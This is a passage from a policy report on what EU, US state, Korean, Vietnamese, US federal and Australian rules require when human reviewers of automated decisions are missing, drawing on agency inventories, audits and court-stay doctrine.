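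The broad reading rests on the purpose of oversight, which under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. If the supplier expected caseworkers to catch most of the 8% of recommendations that are mistaken, the system is more dangerous without them, and an agency that knows this has reason to think the system presents a risk. It would also be strange if an agency that followed its instructions had to suspend a risky system, while one that ignored them could keep running it and contest the fine.

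The narrow reading also seems to give claimants less protection when the supplier writes better instructions. Suppose the instructions require only that a trained caseworker review each recommendation. The service with 20 caseworkers can claim to comply, because somebody opens every file. If its own tests then show that harmful errors get through, it has evidence that use in accordance with the instructions is risky, and it must suspend use even under the narrow reading. But if the instructions require 12 minutes per file, the same service is in breach of them, and the duty to suspend seems not to apply.

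No court has yet had to choose between the readings, since the duty doesn't apply until December 2027. The wording favours the narrow reading when an agency knows only that some posts are vacant. Once the agency has evidence that reviewers are missing harmful errors, relying on that reading would carry considerable legal risk.

Under either reading, the agency cannot carry on as before, because Article 26(2) contains no exception for a hiring freeze. On the broad reading, it must suspend the system and notify its supplier and the regulator when it discovers the shortage. On the narrow reading, it could comply again by limiting the system to the 480 recommendations a day that its caseworkers can review, and Article 26(5) would not require it to notify anyone.

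Fines may also do little to deter public bodies. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a deployer's duties. But it lets each member state decide to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so an understaffed benefits agency might face no fine in some countries.

A regulator can intervene, though not quickly. According to Perez, no public authority has power over the stop function that Article 14 requires. If a market surveillance authority finds that a system presents a risk and doesn't comply with the Act, it must order the operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. Recall can include disabling its use. The authority sets a deadline of up to 15 working days. The benefits service leaves 720 recommendations a day without a proper review, which could add up to 10,800 by the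 deadline.

### When a judge or regulator cannot answer in time

The Act is much more explicit about emergencies in which a user needs permission but can't wait for it. Most of these rules concern remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The table also includes a two-person check, which has no emergency procedure.

| Use | Who must approve | Can use begin first? | Time limit | After a refusal |
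|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification by police in public places (Article 5) | A judge or an independent administrative authority | Yes, in a justified emergency | Police must ask within 24 hours | Stop at once; delete all data, results and outputs |
| Later biometric search for a suspect or convicted person (Article 26(10)) | A judge, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review | Yes | Police must ask without undue delay, and within 48 hours | Stop at once; delete the linked personal data |
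| Acting on a remote biometric match (Article 14(5)) | Two competent, trained people with authority | No | None | Take no action on the match |
| Using a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete (Article 46) | The market surveillance authority | Yes, for police and civil protection authorities in an emergency | They must ask during or after use, without undue delay | Stop at once; discard all results and outputs |

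The 24-hour and 48-hour limits apply to the police's request, not to the judge's decision. If the police ask on time and the court takes a week to reply, neither article sets a date by which the search must stop while they wait. National rules may fill this gap. Deleting a match from the file is also an incomplete remedy, because it doesn't undo an arrest based on it.

Article 26(10) exempts police from needing authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. It also prohibits them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output, however urgent the case.

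Under the two-person check, if only one qualified verifier is on shift, no one may act on the match until a second has confirmed it. The Act provides no grace period. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate, so a police commander who is short of staff one night can't invoke the exception alone.

Article 46 lets an authority permit a system for a limited period before the provider has completed the conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14. The derogation therefore postpones the assessment but does not release an agency without reviewers from its staffing duties as a deployer.

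The Act allows provisional use when a judge is unavailable, but the results must be discarded if the judge later refuses approval. It provides no such provisional period for an agency that lacks enough ordinary reviewers, and sets no deadline for finding them.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Many of these duties don't apply yet. The rules on live biometric identification have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as employment, credit and public benefits, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Bauer reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I) to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Article 14, which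 contains the design duty.

Article 26 therefore doesn't require a benefits agency in the EU to provide staff for human oversight until 2 December 2027. Until then, Bauer argues, only contracts can settle whether a capable human oversees an AI system. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and took comments on them until 23 June 2026. According to Bauer, under the draft, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output. But the guidelines address classification, which doesn't determine when a deployer must suspend a system.

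### Colorado's limit of commercial reasonableness

Colorado's law is due to take effect sooner, on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It replaces a stricter 2024 law. The legislature removed requirements including risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026).

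The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) doesn't make human oversight a condition of running a system, so a company may let software refuse loans or reject tenants without anyone looking at the cases. But if a person suffers an adverse outcome in a covered field, such as employment, housing, lending or insurance, the company must offer them an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

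The definition of meaningful human review requires a reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, is trained for the task, and considers the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must not default to the system's output, and needs enough information to understand the system's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors. The definition includes no requirement about time.

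The bill doesn't define "commercially reasonable", and businesses want the phrase to remain a real limit on their duty to offer human review. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) warns that small companies have few staff to act as independent reviewers and that some specialised fields have few qualified people. Companies that handle thousands of adverse outcomes could also find review slow and costly. Crenshaw argues that a flexible standard lets each company offer what it can, whereas an absolute right to review might lead smaller ones to give up useful tools or leave the Colorado market.

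The cost of review depends heavily on how many people ask for it. Suppose a lender refuses 50,000 applications a year and a careful review takes an hour. A reviewer who spends 4.8 hours a day on cases, 230 days a year, can do about 1,100 reviews, so reviewing every refusal would take about 45 people. If only 4% of refused applicants ask for review, two people are enough. A large lender would struggle to show that paying two salaries is commercially unreasonable, although a company with three employees might have a better case.

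The limit also rewards poor preparation unless regulators interpret it strictly. A company that dismissed its reviewers when it bought the software could argue that review is now too expensive because it has no reviewers. The statutory phrase refers to what is reasonable for a business and doesn't mention what the applicant stands to lose. Since the system may keep operating when review is unavailable, the applicant bears the consequences of the shortage.

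The state's draft rules would address part of this problem. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the rules list factors for judging commercial reasonableness and create a presumption in favour of review for some adverse outcomes. Crenshaw says the presumption covers a "basic human need", a term the draft doesn't define, and asks the state to clarify that a job doesn't automatically count as one. Crenshaw also objects to provisions that would require an independent reviewer and forbid using automated decision-making technology to assist the review.

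For understaffed companies, the most important proposal is a hold. A company would have 45 days to complete its review and, where possible, would have to keep an adverse outcome from taking effect until then. A landlord short of reviewers would have to delay ending a lease, so the shortage would burden the landlord too. Crenshaw calls this highly disruptive for lenders, landlords and employers, and wants an exception wherever a hold is infeasible or the decision is urgent. If regulators granted that exception freely, a company could avoid the hold because it was too busy to review the case.

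The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also make missing reviewers easier to notice, because a notice of an adverse outcome would have to describe the role that any human reviewers played. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October 2026, and the statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Marmor and colleagues explain that, until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

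### A chatbot that would have waited for a moderator

A California bill would have kept a chatbot silent when no human reviewer was available. Assembly Bill 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, covered companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations with users over time. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), if a user made a statement that reasonably indicated an intent to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have shown a warning and contact details for a crisis line. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have stopped responding.

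The pause could have ended only after a human moderator, who would have been an employee or agent of the company, had reviewed the statements in context and decided what to do. The moderator would have had to document the reasons. The options included ending the pause, suspending the user's account and contacting the authorities.

The committee's summary mentions no deadline for the moderator, so a company with no moderator on duty at three in the morning would have had to keep its chatbot silent until one arrived. That would have given the company a reason to hire night staff, but it could also have left a distressed user without a conversation they were relying on. The bill's supporters thought a break could interrupt harmful rumination, and the pause message would have directed the user to human counsellors. Whether pausing is the safer default depends on how many users would contact a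 counsellor and how many would be left alone.

The trade association CCIA (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, arguing that such detailed requirements could create privacy risks and prevent companies from adapting their safety practices to new guidance and users' needs. The bill reached the state senate on 21 May 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1988*, 2026) but did not become law. Perez notes that even this proposal left the decision to the company's own staff.

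California already has a weaker condition for deploying companion chatbots. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a company must prevent its chatbot from engaging with users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Software can make that referral automatically, so the condition doesn't require a human reviewer to be available.

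### Korea, Vietnam and the wider survey

South Korean law provides more clearly for an official order when oversight is missing. Its Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, requires providers of high-impact AI to assign human management and oversight. As Perez explains, the science minister can investigate a suspected breach and then order the company to stop or correct it. A company without overseers could receive such an order even if nobody had been harmed. But the order would come only after an investigation, and it would require the company only to end the violation, which it might do by hiring overseers.

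An older Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the central government without a dedicated institution.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping an AI system more completely than any other national law Perez examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require suspension. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act before an incident if they determine there is a risk of serious harm. The loss of half an agency's reviewers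 would not by itself meet either condition.

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, Korea's two framework acts and Vietnam's law. Of these, only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others target a service or its use. In California, for example, a provider must revoke the licence of a customer that has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content.

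The proportion would be seven out of 28, rather than seven out of 40, if the 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots were counted as one. Perez counts powers to stop a system for any reason, not only when oversight is missing, and the triggers in these seven are mostly risks, incidents, illegal content or other legal violations. Korea's newer act comes closest to treating missing oversight as a trigger, because failing to assign overseers is one of the violations that can lead to an order.

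The survey also leaves out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, and some of these laws are stricter. Perez cites a Texas insurance law that forbids companies reviewing medical treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly". If no human is available to make that determination, the company can't lawfully have the software issue it. No separate power to suspend the software is needed, although a patient may still have to wait for an answer.

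## What happened when governments told agencies to comply or stop?

The US federal government has come closest to a general suspension rule, though only for its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the White House, set out the rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. If a use doesn't meet them, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

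The seven practices require an agency to test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators, and collect feedback from users and the public. The agency must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

If the imaginary benefits service were a federal agency, M-25-21 would presume its software to be high-impact, because it helps decide whether people stay eligible for benefits. Twenty caseworkers facing 1,200 recommendations a day don't look like suitable oversight. But the memorandum sets no minimum staffing or review time, and the agency makes the first judgement about what is suitable. It is therefore unclear when understaffing would count as non-compliance and trigger the memorandum's strict consequences.

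### Ways to keep a system running

Under M-25-21, an agency can avoid the minimum practices by running the system as a pilot of limited scale and duration, certified by the agency's chief AI officer. People must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". M-25-21 sets no numerical limit on a pilot's size or length.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system on either of two grounds. One is that complying would, on balance, put people's safety or rights at greater risk. The other is that complying would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work, which is the ground an agency short of reviewers would probably use. The officer must base the waiver on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary.

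Reclassifying a use takes less work. A use is high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that uses for certain purposes, including fraud detection in government services, are high-impact. An official can rebut the presumption by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation, and the minimum practices then no longer apply to that use.

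M-25-21 exempts intelligence agencies from the practices. It also excludes AI used as a component of a national security system, whichever agency runs it.

### The 2024 version and OMB's authority

The Biden administration had already told agencies to comply or stop. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, set a deadline of 1 December 2024 and offered waivers on the same two grounds. It was stricter than M-25-21 about reclassification, requiring the chief AI officer to make the decision personally, after a documented risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, OMB receives the explanation only if it asks.

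The earlier version also let an agency request an extension of up to a year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time. The agency had to explain the delay, describe its interim safeguards and submit a plan for full compliance. An extension would have suited an office waiting for new reviewers to start work, because the office had to document the shortage and fix it by a set date. M-25-21 has no such extension, so an agency a few months short of compliance in April 2026 had to stop, use one of the exits or miss the deadline.

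In its response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB reported that one commenter doubted it had the statutory authority to order agencies to comply or stop. OMB replied that it could do so under the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act, and its older power to set binding policy on federal information technology.

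Other commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in advance, noting that the relevant statutes and executive orders didn't specify such consequences. M-25-21 also sets no penalty for missing the deadline and creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit through a non-compliant system would need another law to challenge the decision.

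### What agencies reported in April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the federal technology news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and checked their public inventories of AI uses. The results varied a good deal.

| Agency | What it reported or changed | What remained unclear or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | No active non-compliant uses; anything below standard "paused or discontinued" | The statement gave no names or numbers |
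| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired | The details were the department's own account |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring protocols in progress; independent review incomplete |
| State | No uses decommissioned | The inventory showed one high-impact pilot retired, and no appeal process for the other two uses |
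| Energy | Its two deployed high-impact uses relabelled as not high-impact | No reply to FedScoop |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A records system relabelled as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| General Services Administration | No uses terminated for non-compliance | The inventory did not sort uses by risk |

Labor's statement is the clearest claim that the rule made an agency stop something. Labor's new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, so outsiders can't tell what the agency paused or whether it did so because human oversight was missing.

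The NASA and EPA inventories are harder to reconcile with the rule. M-25-21 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment, including an independent review, before deployment. NASA reported in its inventory that it had not finished that review. The EPA had a deployed high-impact use that still did not meet the requirements after the deadline to comply or stop.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, didn't accept the shutdown as an excuse, because the department had known about the deadline for a year.

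FedScoop described only one waiver in use. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. M-25-21 didn't require that review, because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found that 17 of 20 compliance plans from autumn 2025 discussed waivers, but no agency confirmed having approved one. Agencies can avoid granting a waiver by reclassifying a use as not high-impact or by missing the deadline without saying so.

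### Later inventories and audits

Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July 2026. The department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk management information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot", although the department reported that it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also removed the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress".

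The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and supplied information about its safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security also retired four AI uses, including ICE's Hurricane Score, which had rated since 2019 how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond, and a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. The department may have retired these tools to comply, but it could also have done so because they were ineffective or obsolete. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended.

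The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI uses. In September 2026 its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found that it had no process for identifying them and had never convened its AI governance board. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general believed a $300,000 pilot with the software company Palantir, meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans, was high-impact. Managers disagreed, although fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes. The pilot was also missing from the agency's AI inventory.

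USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that the Agriculture Department did not have the minimum practices in place by the deadline. The inspectors chose eight AI uses that might be high-impact and asked for the department's reviews of them, but its technology office had not performed or documented the reviews as required. Of 82 operational AI uses, 73 had started without the security authorisation that department rules require.

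The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) knew which of its AI uses were high-impact but had not finished assessing them. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that auditors examined five deployed high-impact uses that help select work for the agency and found no documented impact assessment for two of them. The other three had been assessed under older guidance. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS promised to complete its assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

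On a plain reading of M-25-21, the two IRS uses without assessments should have stopped in April. The auditors instead recommended that the IRS improve its compliance, and the IRS agreed. The Agriculture inspectors similarly made four recommendations for new controls and processes, with completion dates as late as 31 December 2026, and didn't call for any AI use to stop in the meantime.

### Did the rule work quietly?

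Some agencies probably fixed or dropped their riskiest systems without announcing it. The best evidence is Veterans Affairs, which accounted for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses that agencies reported government-wide, according to GovExec (2026). It published compliance details for all 90 that it still had in operation and withdrew four others, which suggests it was taking the rule seriously.

Particular withdrawals are harder to attribute to the rule, because agencies routinely retire software. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that roughly 9% of about 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory were already retired. That is more than 300 uses, all counted before the deadline. Without a stated reason for each retirement, outsiders cannot distinguish a suspension from ordinary turnover.

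The evidence of relabelling is more direct. Energy, the EPA and Homeland Security all downgraded uses in the first inventories they posted around or after the deadline. Some of the downgrades may have been right. The two uses Energy downgraded were general office assistants from Microsoft, which may seldom be the principal basis for a decision about anyone. Homeland Security downgraded a visa database because, it said, the database works as an advanced search function. That downgrade is debatable, since officers use the function to detect fraud by facial recognition.

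In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, encouraged more reclassification. It advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will plainly influence who gets hired.

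OPM's argument uses human review as a reason not to apply the rule that requires human oversight. The argument could be sound where officials form their own view, but it fails if they are too rushed to read the file, or if they follow recommendations as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did. The tool would then be a principal basis for the decision again and should return to the high-impact list. But M-25-21 does not require an agency to monitor a tool once it has classified it as low-impact, so the agency may not find out that its officials have stopped forming their own view.

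### Did agencies lack the staff to comply?

In *Who Governs Government AI?*, written for the Federation of American Scientists before the deadline, Langevin (2026) predicted that compliance would depend on agencies' capacity. Langevin argued that M-25-21 leaves each agency to build its own system for assessing risk and granting waivers, which well-funded agencies can do but small ones may not be able to. The example was the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., and was still developing its procedures. About 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025, and the cuts eliminated whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps.

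The results only partly fit this account. The five departments that had posted no update were all large, while several small agencies said they had no high-impact uses to bring into compliance. The Small Business Administration's experience suggests that an agency can also report no such uses because nobody has looked for them. Lack of capacity may therefore be more common in small agencies than their inventories indicate.

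Large agencies can run short of staff too. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that staff reductions had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. An IRS official told GAO that the agency might shelve a model for choosing tax returns to audit because, FedScoop reported, there might be nobody left to do the audits. The shortage would then stop the use of the model by making its output useless, even without OMB's rule.

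Both watchdog reports also describe how the agencies set priorities. The Agriculture inspectors attributed the failures to a process that put implementing AI ahead of governance and security. IRS managers acknowledged the value of standard documentation but had not made it a priority. Poor compliance predates the recent cuts, and Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI directives.

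Relabelling and missed deadlines are therefore more common in the public record than documented stops. Staff shortages probably made both more likely, but the inventories include too few reasons to show by how much. None of the withdrawals that FedScoop or the inspectors describe was attributed to human overseers being unavailable.

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they use.

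Rojas was describing an approach to IT work, not announcing department policy. The approach could be reasonable for low-impact tasks, because restricting an agent's privileges works even when nobody is on duty. But the Agriculture Department also runs the federal food aid programme, and limiting network access doesn't prevent software from misjudging a family's income. If the department applied the same approach to eligibility decisions, M-25-21 would require it to restore suitable oversight, obtain a waiver or stop using the software.

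### Australia's pause on benefit cancellations

Australia stopped an automated process over a more specific failure. Its Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment payments who miss obligations such as appointments and job applications. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) found that an automated process had cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. A 2022 law change had made cancellation discretionary, so a decision-maker had to consider each person's circumstances first, but the process kept cancelling payments without that step.

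The employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024. In 2025 its secretary, Natalie James, extended the pause to other decisions to reduce or cancel payments under the framework, until the department was satisfied that such decisions were lawful. Payment suspensions continued, so people could still go without money for a time.

This pause was easier to order than many of the American ones would have been. The law required a human judgement in each case, so any decision made without one was defective, and officials didn't have to debate whether oversight was "suitable" overall. Pausing also let people keep their payments. Even so, the cancellations ran for more than two years before anyone halted them.

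M-25-21 might not have applied to a similar American system. Its definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-written rules, and much of the automation in benefit systems works that way. Stopping a person's payment without the required human judgement does the same harm even when the software is simple.

### Military targeting

OMB presumes that using AI for attacks that could seriously injure people is high-impact. But the comply-or-stop rule excludes national security systems, so it largely doesn't cover military targeting software, and the Pentagon is left to follow its own policies. In 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close or cut the offices that help commanders prevent and investigate civilian harm.

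The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

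Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if a human made the final decision, oversight may have been inadequate, because that depends on how long someone examined the target and whether they had current information about the building. The pace of the strikes doesn't show that oversight was inadequate, since many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets months earlier. There is also no public evidence that the staff whose jobs the Pentagon cut would have reviewed this target.

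## What can court stays teach about waiting for review?

Under OMB's rule, agencies had to decide for themselves whether software could keep running while a required review was unfinished. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. An order can take effect before the judges reviewing it have decided whether it was lawful, so a court can grant a stay, which suspends the order during the review. The law on stays addresses who has to justify a pause and what to do when nobody yet knows who is right, two questions that an understaffed benefits office also needs answered.

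### Why courts pause an order they have not yet reviewed

The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, from Cameroon, had applied for asylum, saying he had been persecuted for joining protests. The immigration authorities turned him down and ordered his removal. He asked an appeals court to review their refusal to reopen his case, and to stop the government from deporting him in the meantime. If he was right about the danger in Cameroon, a ruling in his favour after he was deported might come too late to help him. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a court should not have to choose between "justice on the fly" and a careful review that may turn out to be an "idle ceremony".

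A stay has costs too, because it delays orders that may well be lawful. The Court held that nobody has a right to one, even if they would suffer irreparable harm without it. The person asking must persuade the judge, who considers four factors:

1. whether the applicant has made a strong showing that they are likely to win;
2. whether the applicant will suffer irreparable injury without a stay;
3. whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties;
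4. where the public interest lies.

The first two factors matter most, and a mere possibility of winning or of being harmed does not satisfy them. When the government is the opponent, the third and fourth factors merge. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to apply the factors and decide whether Nken should get a stay.

Courts use nearly the same test for a preliminary injunction, which orders a party to do or stop doing something before the case is decided. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups argued that the Navy should have prepared an environmental impact statement before training with sonar off southern California. A lower court had ordered the Navy to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The U.S. Supreme Court lifted that restriction, holding that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible,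 and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even likely harm to the animals. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that a plaintiff with a very strong legal case should be able to get an injunction even when harm is less likely.

The majority also pointed out that the groups' legal claim was about a missing document. If the law required an impact statement, a court could order the Navy to write one while the training continued. So in *Winter* the absence of a required safeguard did not by itself justify stopping the activity. This reasoning applies only partly to a benefits office, because an impact statement is a single study of a whole programme, whereas a caseworker's approval is part of every decision. If the office supplies the approval later, somebody may already have gone a month without money.

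*Nken* also distinguishes a stay, which suspends the legal force of an order, from an injunction, which directs somebody's conduct. Holding a termination until a caseworker approves it resembles a stay, because the recommendation has no effect in the meantime, whatever the software does. Ordering the office to switch off the software is more like an injunction and is usually more intrusive.

### The four factors in a benefits office

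In the imaginary state-wide service from earlier, 720 recommended terminations a day get no proper review, and 8% of recommendations are mistaken. Should those 720 terminations wait until they get one?

The chance that review will change an outcome depends on whether we consider one claimant or all of them. A claimant picked at random has an 8% chance of being in the right, far short of a strong showing. But 8% of 720 is about 58 people, so the day's batch almost certainly contains wrongful terminations. A judge considering each claimant separately, knowing only the 8% figure, would refuse every request and let all 58 wrongful terminations go ahead. Some claimants could make a stronger case, for example by showing that the tax record belongs to someone else with the same name, but they would first have to find out that the software had relied on it.

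The claimants could also argue that the office broke its own rule that a caseworker must approve each termination. All 720 would probably win on that point, but for most of them the resulting review would confirm the termination. Under *Winter*, a broken procedure isn't enough to justify a pause, so the decision to grant one would depend largely on the harm.

Whether harm counts as irreparable depends on how well the system for repairing it works. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Nken* that deportation is not always irreparable, because people can pursue their appeals from abroad and the government can bring them back if they win. Three years later, according to the Wikipedia article *Nken v. Holder*, the government admitted in a letter to the Court that its briefing had made its returns of wrongly removed people seem more reliable than they were.

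Back pay has the same role in a benefits office. It makes up for a missed payment only if the office discovers the mistake and pays before a family loses its home. An agency that calls the harm reversible should be able to say how many wrongful benefit terminations it has reversed and how long the reversals took.

A pause also affects other people. While the 720 recommendations wait, the service keeps paying about 662 people who are no longer entitled, and a programme with a fixed budget may have less for everyone else. The public interest is divided because taxpayers want the office to end mistaken payments but keep making correct ones. The public interest also depends on what the pause covers. Pausing the software's reminders about missing documents would cause claimants to miss deadlines without making anyone safer.

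On these facts, the factors favour pausing the terminations, mainly because people on low incomes can't easily wait for back pay. The case for a pause would be much weaker if the software were cancelling parking permits.

### Who has to justify the pause?

Under *Nken*, the applicant must justify the stay, so if the judge can't tell who is right, the deportation goes ahead. Until 1996, most people who appealed a deportation order got an automatic stay, because the courts lost the power to hear an appeal once the person left the country. Congress then let appeals continue from abroad and abolished the automatic stay.

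German administrative law starts from the opposite position. Durner (2021), in *Vorläufiger und vorbeugender Rechtsschutz*, explains that an official decision is normally enforceable whether or not it is lawful, but an admissible objection blocks enforcement, which is called suspensive effect. Durner traces interim protection to the constitution's guarantee of effective legal protection. Section 80 of the administrative court code, in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, lets an authority override the pause if immediate execution is in the public interest or in a party's overriding interest. The authority must give its reasons in writing, except when it takes a designated emergency measure. A court can then restore all or part of the pause, limit how long it lasts, and order the authority to undo any enforcement already carried out.

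The exceptions are broad, covering taxes and fees, urgent police measures and anything else that a statute exempts. A teaching handout from Universität Siegen notes that, under one such statute, an objection does not suspend the withdrawal or reduction of Germany's basic income support for jobseekers. Those are the decisions that matter most to a benefits office. So each country has used both defaults.

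| Decision under review | What happens during the review | Who must act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| US deportation order before the 1996 reform | Paused for most people | The court, by directing otherwise |
| US deportation order since the reform | Takes effect | The applicant, by persuading a court |
| Most German administrative decisions | Paused once the person objects | The authority, by justifying immediate execution |
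| German cut in basic income support | Takes effect | The claimant, by persuading a court |

A case from Bavaria shows what the last row can mean for a claimant. In July 2022 an authority issued a decision on a woman's basic income support, and she objected. In December a lower court ruled on her request for urgent help. In February 2023, more than six months after the authority's decision, LSG München (2023), the higher social court, overturned the lower court's ruling, suspended the authority's decision and ordered provisional payments.

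The court had to order the payments separately because a pause only preserves what a person already has. Somebody who objects to the refusal of a new benefit gets nothing while the objection is pending, as the Universität Siegen handout also explains. Suspending the refusal still leaves the applicant without the benefit.

### Why the default decides so many cases

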